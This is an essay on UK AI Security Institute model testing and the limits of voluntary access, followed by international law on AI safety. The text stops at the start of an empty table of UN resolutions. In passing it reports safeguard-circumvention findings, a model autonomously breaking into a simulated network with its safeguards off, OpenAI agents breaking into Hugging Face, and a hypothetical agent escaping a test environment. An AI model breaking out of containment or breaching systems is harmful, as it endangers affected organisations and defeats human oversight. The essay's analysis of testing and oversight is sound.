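The UK government set up AISI in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, says AISI was the first public body any state had set up to work on the safety of advanced AI. AISI's main job is to test new types of model before and after release. It is part of the civil service and has no statute of its own, so it cannot demand a model, fine a company or block a release.

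AISI began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In a 2026 reorganisation, the government created a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has posts in both that department and the Cabinet Office, and attends cabinet. In December, AISI's website still listed the institute under the old department. Which department it belongs to makes little difference to developers, since no department has the power to make them hand over a model.

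AISI receives £80 million a year, according to Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared this with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year, or about £25,000 for every pound AISI receives. Much of the £2 trillion pays for chips and buildings, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in expertise. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said AISI had "over a hundred" technical staff, nearly three times the 36 people in the EU AI Office's unit for the most advanced models.

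### From access to publication

The developer and AISI first agree on which version of the model AISI will test and for how long. AISI usually works through an API, as customers do, but the developer may also provide a version without safeguards, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Testers can use this version to find out what the model could do for someone who had broken its safeguards or stolen its weights, and the version with safeguards to find out how hard they are to break.

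AISI then gives the model sets of questions and long practical tasks, and its experts try to get past the safeguards. It runs many of these tests with Inspect, software it wrote and published. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect.

AISI reports the flaws it finds to the developer, which can fix them before release. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on ways around a new agent's biological safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI has said since 2024 that companies remain responsible for release decisions, so a completed test does not amount to approval.

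Finally, AISI may publish its own report, and the developer may summarise the findings in the document it releases with the model. Both have reasons to leave out details, since a full account of a successful attack would help attackers. The public therefore sees only part of the results, often after the model is on sale.

### What is public about the agreements

In 2025 the UK government published broad memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which state that they are not legally binding. The detailed terms on which AISI tests particular models are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice a developer must give, whether AISI is entitled to a version without safeguards, or whether the developer can object to a publication.

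Some of those terms may well be binding, especially any on confidentiality, because companies rarely show trade secrets to outsiders without an enforceable promise not to disclose them. AISI could then be legally required to keep a developer's secrets, while the developer had made only a political commitment to give AISI access.

### How deep voluntary access can go

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a test of the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the paper, security specialists had reviewed the network's design and nobody had planted a way in. A model had to find real weaknesses and work out how to combine them.

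Both models succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model had some advantages that a real attacker would lack: OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. The test shows how capable the model is, but not that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

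OpenAI's customers cannot switch off those safeguards, so AISI could run this test only because the company helped. This suggests that a willing developer will give a trusted tester much more access than the public gets. The European Commission can demand even deeper access, including to the weights, but only through a legal procedure.

UK law did not require OpenAI to act on the result, and GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the market when AISI published it. The National Cyber Security Centre instead advised possible victims, telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

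### When access failed

AISI's access was much less reliable at first. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, though companies had agreed at Bletchley six months earlier to allow such testing. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. It also said ministers should be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate (Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*).

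Two years later the government described a much better position. In a May 2026 debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. "Engaged" could mean anything from a full test to a meeting, but Anthropic had at least involved AISI before deploying Mythos, which has unusual hacking abilities.

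In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A US official said that the request matched existing policy and applied "because they're American companies", and the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and released it only to a set of US organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that AISI would not get these models either.

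The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported the decision on 12 October, and Narayan confirmed the same day that AISI was evaluating the latest models. By then customers had been using the three models released on 22 September for almost three weeks. If AISI got them only in October, it could not have found flaws before their release.

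The 2024 dispute was about whether companies would keep their word. In 2026 the companies may have been willing, but a third party with more influence over them objected. Developers must weigh a British request against what their own government wants, and the UK had no legal right to insist.

### CAISI and the American version of consent

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency within the Commerce Department. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department announced the memoranda but did not publish their text. Later that year, the US institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute.

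In June 2025 the department renamed the institute CAISI and narrowed its mandate. CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for national security risks (mainly cyber, biological and chemical), and assess foreign models. Unlike AISI, it also represents American interests against foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome. Neither institute can compel access to a model or stop its release.

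Neither body needs permission to test a model whose weights are public. In 2025 CAISI downloaded models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, ran them on its own machines and published a critical report. Developers cannot take back public weights, so either body can use such tests to warn users but not to prevent the release.

More powerful agencies also work in CAISI's field. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models Order 14409's voluntary scheme covers. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials started telling developers which organisations could use their newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) describes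 the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

The two countries have much the same arrangement on paper, but an American developer that refuses CAISI is refusing a government that buys its products and in June forced Anthropic to switch off two models. AISI has no comparable leverage. It attracts developers mainly through the quality of its tests and the credibility they gain by passing them.

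### A developer that says no

If a developer refused to show AISI a model before launching it in Britain, the institute could wait for the launch and open an account. But it would be testing the public version, with safeguards on, and the terms of service might forbid trying to break those safeguards. Ministers could name the company, as the 2024 committee wanted, or stop buying from it, but they could not fine it or delay the launch. In the EU, refusing the Commission access is itself a ground for a fine.

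If a developer's published safety framework promised that the UK's AISI would test every new model, breaking that promise would probably violate California's SB 53, and the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty. The UK has no equivalent law, so the promise may be enforceable only in California.

A developer can also let AISI test a model and then ignore the result. Suppose AISI finds, a week before launch, that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, but the company disagrees about the severity and releases it on schedule. AISI can warn ministers and the security services. It can also publish its finding if its agreement with the company allows, but doing so might alert attackers to the capability, and the company could deny AISI access to its next model. Narayan's message to companies in October was "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks,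 but he had no legal power to enforce it.

### The promise to legislate

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, contained a similar commitment. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill the following year would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, with its own legal footing and some independence from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued for a similar change, but with AISI remaining a technical body without regulatory powers.

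The government never introduced the bill. A government witness told an inquiry that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the technology, and pointed to AISI as a way to build expertise within the state first, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The government did gain a power to regulate AI safety in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but ministers had not used it as of mid-October. Rough describes the power as particularly concerned with harms from illegal AI-generated content, so it would be an awkward basis for a duty to share unreleased models.

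Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out measures the government announced on 12 October. The firmest was to extend two pilots in which officials had used AI to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Most of the others were plans for further study. The government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks, including loss of control, "look at" how organisations could identify and report near misses, and work out how to respond to incidents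 involving AI agents.

The choice of bill also matters, because the bill's main purpose is to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities. Ministers had brought data centres within its scope too. New duties would most naturally fall on the operators of these services and data centres. A Californian developer training a model in Texas could remain outside the bill unless Parliament rewrote it to cover developers.

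In his speech that day, Narayan recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them. He concluded that institutions with expertise matter as much as laws. This is fair, and AISI is a good example of such an institution. But the comparison also supports the case for a statute, because AISI's hundred experts need companies' agreement to test their models, while the first four inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills.

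### The committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, opened an inquiry on 13 October. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and asked how those companies work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

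Five weeks later came the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but warns that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and a company disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. For most of them, a rule or promise elsewhere offers at least a partial comparison:

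| Gap in the UK | Closest comparison elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | EU Code of Practice, though companies set their own thresholds |
| Statutory powers of access to models | EU AI Act, Article 92 |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Outside evaluators under the EU Code; auditors under the Accord |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use before release | EU Code; California's summaries of internal risks |
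| Evidence of safety before release | Model reports under the EU Code |
| Mandatory incident reporting | EU AI Act; California and New York statutes |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | EU systemic-risk duties, which also cover open models |
| Liability and redress | Negligence and public nuisance claims in US courts |
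| Protection for whistleblowers | California's SB 53, for some employees |

A statutory power would close this gap only if Parliament specified what "access" to a model means. AISI can already buy the public version of a model, so a right to that version would add little. A more useful right would let AISI test the model before release, with enough time and, where necessary, with safeguards off. Parliament would also have to decide which models the power covers, or AISI would face hundreds of minor ones. The EU's compute threshold shows how quickly such a limit can become outdated.

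**Incident reporting.** British law already requires organisations to report some incidents. An organisation that loses personal data may have to tell the privacy regulator within 72 hours, and operators of essential services must report serious disruptions. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test environment and broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital might have to report the attack. The developer would have no general duty to explain how its agent got out, though it would know far more about the cause. If the agent escaped but did no damage, possibly nobody would have to report it. The government's October plan on near misses might fill part of this gap if the reporting duty covers developers.

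The UK has no law designed to let ministers keep a dangerous AI model off the market. Such a law could let them delay a launch, order better safeguards or withdraw a model already on sale. These powers would be most valuable before a model's weights are openly released, because copies can't be recalled afterwards.

The power to stop a model also depends on closing some of the other gaps. If the law did not define unacceptable risk, a minister could block one company's model and allow a rival's equally dangerous one, and the courts would have little basis for judging the decision. Without a right of access, the minister would have to rely on the developer's own evidence. A legislature that wanted only one of the ten reforms would do better to choose access, because it makes most of the others workable.

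The UK's jurisdiction limits what it can require because, as the committee points out, American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models outside its legal reach. A British statute could still impose duties on companies that sell models in the UK, as the AI Act does in the EU. It would be much harder to apply to a model that a company used only in its own offices abroad, or to weights that anyone could download from a foreign website.

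### The government's answer so far

Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal response is not due until January 2027. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation to require independent testing. The day before, Metreweli had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight models, before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine.

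According to Business Quarter, Reynolds argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so Britain acting alone could do little to constrain it and might lose access to technology it needs to defend itself. The government prefers to seek common safeguards through its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of domestic protections before those talks finish, and Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

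Reynolds has a point about leverage. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and a company might decide that launching there was not worth an extra month of tests. Britain would not be safer if it received each defensive tool a month after its attackers did. But his objection is mainly to laws that slow development down. A duty to give AISI access to models that a company already plans to sell in Britain is a smaller demand, and the largest developers have often given this access voluntarily. If they continued to do so, the law would be a small burden on them. Going without a British law has not protected access to American technology either. The US government cut off foreign users in June and British testers in September for its own reasons.

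### Would powers cost AISI its access?

The more serious objection is that enforcement powers could make developers less open with AISI. Engineers can tell a tester that cannot fine their company about a flaw they have not yet fixed, and may provide an experimental version to see what the tester finds. If the tester could issue fines, the company's lawyers would want to check every message, and the company might hand over only what the statute required. AISI could also find it harder to recruit researchers who wanted to study models rather than build legal cases. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

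There is some evidence for this worry, but it isn't strong. In the first half of 2026, AISI dealt with Anthropic over Mythos before its deployment, while the EU's AI Office reportedly struggled to get access to the same model. But the office's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so the comparison is better evidence of AISI's skills and relationships than of the effect of penalties. A better test will be whether developers cooperate fully or do only the legal minimum if the Commission starts using its power to demand access.

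The committee wants to protect and strengthen the cooperation behind AISI's work, but also wants the state to have powers that AISI lacks. A separate regulator could reconcile these aims, roughly as in British aviation. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines, while the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash. The Branch does not assign blame, but it has legal powers to obtain evidence. This suggests that a technical body can have a right of access without being the body that punishes.

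Separating AISI from the regulator would make it hard to decide how much AISI should share. If AISI passed on every finding, developers would soon treat the two as one body. If it passed on nothing, the regulator would have to repeat the tests or rely on the companies. Parliament could require AISI to share only findings above a stated level of danger and let it discuss smaller flaws with developers in confidence. Somebody would still have to set that level, which brings back the first gap on the committee's list.

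Staffing is another constraint, because a regulator needs people who can tell when a developer's explanation is wrong, and AISI already employs many of the few such people in government. Dividing them between AISI and a separate regulator could weaken both. However, no existing UK body is an obvious choice for the job. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates their work.

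On balance, the risk to cooperation is a good reason not to give AISI the power to fine, but a weak reason to deny it any right of access. Cooperation has already failed twice, in 2024 and in September 2026, and regulation caused neither failure. A statute would help most with the first kind of failure, where a company prefers not to take part. It would help less when the US government objects, since a developer with conflicting orders from two governments would probably obey its own and delay the British launch. The UK would then at least know it was getting an untested model late, rather than getting it on time and testing it afterwards.

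## Summit declarations and the Council of Europe treaty

Only an agreement between the British and American governments, not a British statute, could have stopped the White House from asking American developers in September 2026 to keep their models from AISI. The British government could have insisted that the White House honour such an agreement only if it was binding. Governments have made a series of agreements on AI safety since 2023, but almost all are political commitments, and the one treaty among them is not yet in force.

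### How to tell a treaty from a declaration

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how states make and leave treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever they call it. States can therefore create legal duties in a memorandum, or sign a charter that creates none, depending on whether they intended to be bound.

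Courts look to the text and the circumstances to decide whether governments intended to be legally bound, and give little weight to what a minister says later. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to conclude a treaty, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the minutes were a treaty because they listed commitments both governments had accepted.

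A reader without legal training can look for the same signs:

| Feature | Usual in a treaty | Usual in a political declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | "shall", "undertake to" | "resolve to", "recognise", "take note of" |
| Name for the states involved | "Parties" | "Participants", "endorsing countries" |
| How a state joins | Signature, then usually ratification | Endorsement, sometimes after the event |
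| Closing provisions | Entry into force, withdrawal, disputes | Plans for the next meeting |
| Registration with the UN | Yes | No |

No single sign settles the matter, but they usually point the same way.

When a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed it is not yet bound by its terms. The state must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. In 2002, the United States made clear that it would not join the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000.

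### Four summits

| Summit | Who joined | Who stayed out | What governments promised on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No country that attended | To identify shared risks, study them together and develop national policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China, which attended the ministers' session | To cooperate on safety science and work towards common risk thresholds |
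| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | The US and the UK | To make AI safe and trustworthy, among many other aims |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No leading AI power | To recognise the importance of security |

All four texts are political commitments. At Bletchley, governments including the US and China acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But they only "resolved" to work together, and a government could claim to have done that by sending an official to a few meetings. The summit did lead to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which gave governments a common account of the evidence.

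The most precise promise came from the ministers in Seoul, who set out to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. That summit ended without an agreed set of thresholds. Companies wrote their own instead, under a separate pledge they had made in Seoul. No government had broken a legal duty, so none had to explain why the thresholds had not been agreed.

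The US and the UK refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The signatories included China, India, France and Germany, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The refusals show that governments care what they sign even when it isn't binding, though refusing had no legal consequences for either country.

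The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*) contains "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, but does not contain "shall", "risk" or "safety". The participants "take note" of seven initiatives, including a charter on access to AI resources and a playbook on resilient infrastructure. A short passage on secure AI supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks "that enable innovation".

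This time the US and the UK both joined. Sources differ on the number of endorsers. The Week put it at 88, the embassy's list has 89 names, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, presumably because more countries endorsed the text later. A treaty's membership is usually clearer, because each state has to deposit a formal document on a recorded date.

This pattern is consistent with the argument of Downs and colleagues, because the declaration with the most support contained the weakest safety commitments. Later hosts also invited more countries, and India deliberately turned the summit towards economic development, both of which may have contributed. Economic development may be a more pressing subject than loss of control for a government whose citizens can barely get access to AI. Still, the summits' commitments on the concerns raised at Bletchley have become weaker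 over time, contrary to any hope that they would gradually become firmer.

### The network of institutes

The leaders in Seoul also agreed to connect the public bodies that study AI safety. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members have mostly worked on testing methods. In joint exercises, they ran similar tests on the same models, including in different languages, to find out why their results differed. This is useful because regulators in two countries can't rely on each other's findings if the same model passes in one laboratory and fails in the other.

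In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. They dropped "safety" from the title, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The new name describes the joint tests quite accurately, so the renaming is weak evidence that the work has changed.

The network is not based on a treaty, and membership gives an institute no right to test another country's models. The UK therefore could not cite its membership to oppose the White House's request in September.

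### The agreement that nobody wrote down

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during an economic summit hosted by China. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government recorded the agreement in a written statement.

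China's official report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should cooperate on AI risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It attributes this only to Xi, whereas it describes a plan for future relations as something "the two sides agreed". The report doesn't mention military decisions.

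A state can take on a legal duty without a written document. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, but it does not change the legal force of oral ones. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that his statement bound Norway. Presidents can commit their countries in the same way, because international law presumes that heads of state speak for their countries.

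However, Ihlen had answered a specific request and written down what he said. There is no agreed wording from Shenzhen, and Bessent gave three versions in one interview. The first requires humans to be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, the second says AI must not be autonomous for "major military actions", and the third says no major operation may begin without human involvement. A warship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first version but probably comply with the other two. All three might permit an officer to approve fifty targets in ten seconds.

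Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), so he probably did not mean to accept a legal duty. The two leaders appear to have made a political commitment at most, and China has not publicly confirmed even that.

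Their September agreements have a firmer basis, though they are also political. After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them together as the seventh item. The White House's version calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and channel, but the substance is the same. If one government ignored a call about an escaped AI agent, the other could cite its published statement, but would have trouble showing that the call should have been answered. Berkowitz (2026) observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents qualify or what each side must tell the other.

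The two governments have given different accounts of such talks before. After Biden met Xi in November 2023, the White House wrote that both leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese statement vaguer, as it listed AI among subjects for cooperation. A year later, the White House reported a narrower understanding between the two leaders that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is easier to interpret than Bessent's because a nuclear launch is a distinct act, while "military decision" can cover almost anything an army does.

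Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the November understanding in writing. Compliance would still be very hard to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer or a program chose a target.

### What the Framework Convention requires

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that countries outside Europe can join and that the treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning.

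The Convention has all the usual features of a treaty. It refers to "Parties", provides for ratification and withdrawal, and begins most of its duties with "Each Party shall". Each party must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In particular, it must:

- apply principles such as equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability;
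- have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate";
- give people whose rights an AI system has violated an accessible remedy;
- assess whether to ban or suspend particular uses;
- give some body the independence and powers to oversee compliance.

These duties are binding but leave each government a great deal of discretion. For example, a state that considered banning a use of AI and decided against it would have met the fourth duty.

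The Convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address" the risks, either by applying the Convention's main chapters to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies but can change it later. Norway has declared that it will apply the chapters to private companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. According to the Convention's explanatory report, such measures can be voluntary and involve no new legislation.

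Three exclusions narrow the treaty further. It does not cover national defence. A party may also exclude activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Nor does the treaty cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

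The treaty's monitoring is weak. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can issue recommendations but cannot inspect a company, fine anyone or order a government to change its law. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they agree on. Someone harmed by a government's AI system could still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but only by showing a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights.

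### Would it reach a frontier developer?

Suppose a state with a frontier developer on its territory has ratified the Convention, and the Convention is in force. The developer plans to sell a model that can help people make biological weapons. An attack could kill many people, so the risk concerns the right to life and falls within the treaty's subject matter. The state therefore has a legal duty to address the risk.

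If the state has chosen to apply the main chapters to companies, it needs measures to assess and reduce the risk, and it would struggle to argue that testing such a model before release was not "appropriate". But the treaty doesn't specify who should run the tests, what result is unacceptable or whether the state must be able to stop the release. A law like California's might be enough to comply.

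A state that has chosen other measures could do much less. It might cite a voluntary pledge such as the Accord and argue that company controls and outside audits address the risk. Another party could reasonably object that an unenforceable pledge is not an appropriate measure for a danger of this size, but no court has automatic jurisdiction to decide the dispute.

Because of the treaty's exclusion for research, the state's duty would be weaker still if the developer used the model only inside its own laboratory. If the model was for the armed forces, the state would have no duty under this treaty. Any duty falls on the state rather than the developer.

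The treaty would therefore require a government to do something about a frontier developer, but very little would be enough. Defenders of this design can fairly answer that a stricter text would have attracted fewer signatures. The US took part in the negotiations as an observer and pressed for the treaty to leave out private companies unless a state chose to include them. A framework convention is also meant to be a starting point, and its parties could add a protocol on frontier models, as the parties to the ozone convention did on chemicals, though they are not required to.

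### Signed but not in force

The Convention had ten signatories, including the UK, the US and the EU, on the day it opened for signature in Vilnius, 5 September 2024, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*. By late October 2026 it had 21, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Later signatories included Japan, Canada and Switzerland. Only the EU has ratified the Convention, at a meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

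| | Signed | Ratified | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Has agreed to be bound once the treaty is in force |
| UK | 5 September 2024 | No | Must not defeat the treaty's purpose |
| US | 5 September 2024 | No | Must not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join |

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three member states. The treaty will then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of the four ratified on 10 January 2027, the wait would end on 10 April and the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

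No individual EU country has signed, so the three member states needed for the treaty to take effect will probably come from the 15 others that have, such as Norway, Ukraine, Moldova and the UK. That is quite achievable, but the treaty would then be in force without the US or China, where most frontier developers are based.

Ratification changes little for companies in the EU. The EU has declared that it will carry out its treaty duties on private companies through the AI Act, so the Act's rules and gaps still determine what companies must do. But once the treaty is in force, the EU will owe its duties to the other parties to the treaty as well as to its own citizens. It could still postpone parts of the Act, because the treaty sets no dates for them, but repealing the Act without a replacement would probably breach the treaty.

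The British government could ratify the treaty after laying it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, provided neither House objected. The treaty would not change British law by itself, so it would not give AISI a right of access. In the US, a treaty usually needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Trump is unlikely to ask for one because he opposes global AI rules.

### A convention on AI safety

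The UK government hopes to agree common safeguards during its presidency of the G20 in 2027, and some proposals go further, calling for an international convention on AI safety. The G20 has no founding treaty and its leaders issue communiqués by consensus, so it cannot adopt a convention as the Council of Europe can. But its members include the US, China, the EU and the UK, so it could start negotiations that another body would finish.

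The rule on entry into force would be one of the hardest parts to write. If the convention needed only a few ratifications, it could take effect without any state that has a frontier developer. If it required all of those states to ratify, any one of them could block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, requires 44 named states to ratify it and has still not entered into force.

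The negotiators could instead start the convention with willing countries and give others a reason to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol did this by restricting its parties' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. Parties to an AI convention might similarly bar a frontier model from their markets until an approved body had tested it, wherever its developer was based. American companies would then have a reason to accept tests even if their government stayed out. The parties would have to be ready for American trade retaliation.

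## What the United Nations can recommend and what it can require

All 193 members of the United Nations have accepted the UN Charter, a treaty that lets the Security Council impose legal duties on them. The Council has never used that power to regulate AI. Almost everything the UN has done on AI comes from the General Assembly, which can do little more than make recommendations. A new convention on AI safety could also create legal duties, but only for the states that joined it.

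### The Assembly and the Council

Article 10 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and "make recommendations" to members. When governments drafted the Charter in 1945, the Philippines proposed letting the Assembly make binding international law, and the other delegations overwhelmingly rejected the proposal. An Assembly resolution on AI therefore creates no legal duty for companies or states, even states that voted for it.

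The main exception is the UN's budget, which the Assembly sets. It also sets each member's share, which the member must pay. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to "accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions. A decision needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) can veto it. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force.

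The Security Council can make recommendations as well as binding decisions, so the wording of its resolutions matters. "Decides that all states shall" normally creates a duty, whereas "calls upon all states" usually doesn't. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that whether a resolution binds depends on its language and circumstances.

### How a recommendation can turn into law

A series of General Assembly resolutions can contribute to customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. A custom forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. Resolutions can be evidence of that belief. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered the Assembly's many resolutions condemning nuclear weapons as illegal and found that they did not prove a customary ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

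Assembly resolutions can also provide the first draft of a treaty. In 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles on outer space, and most of them became binding in the Outer Space Treaty four years later. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted that treaty, but the two leading AI powers have no such common aim yet.

UN texts can also gain legal force through national law, since legislators and judges sometimes borrow from them. Many constitutions contain wording from the Assembly's Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Technical standards can gain legal effect through World Trade Organization rules, which generally require governments to base their technical regulations for goods on relevant international standards, where these exist and would work. For example, if UN discussions led to an accepted international standard for testing AI in medical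 devices, a government might have to use it or justify a different one.

All these routes are slow, and each depends on states continuing to support the text after they have adopted it.

### The resolutions so far

| Date | Text | How the Assembly adopted it |
|---|---|---|
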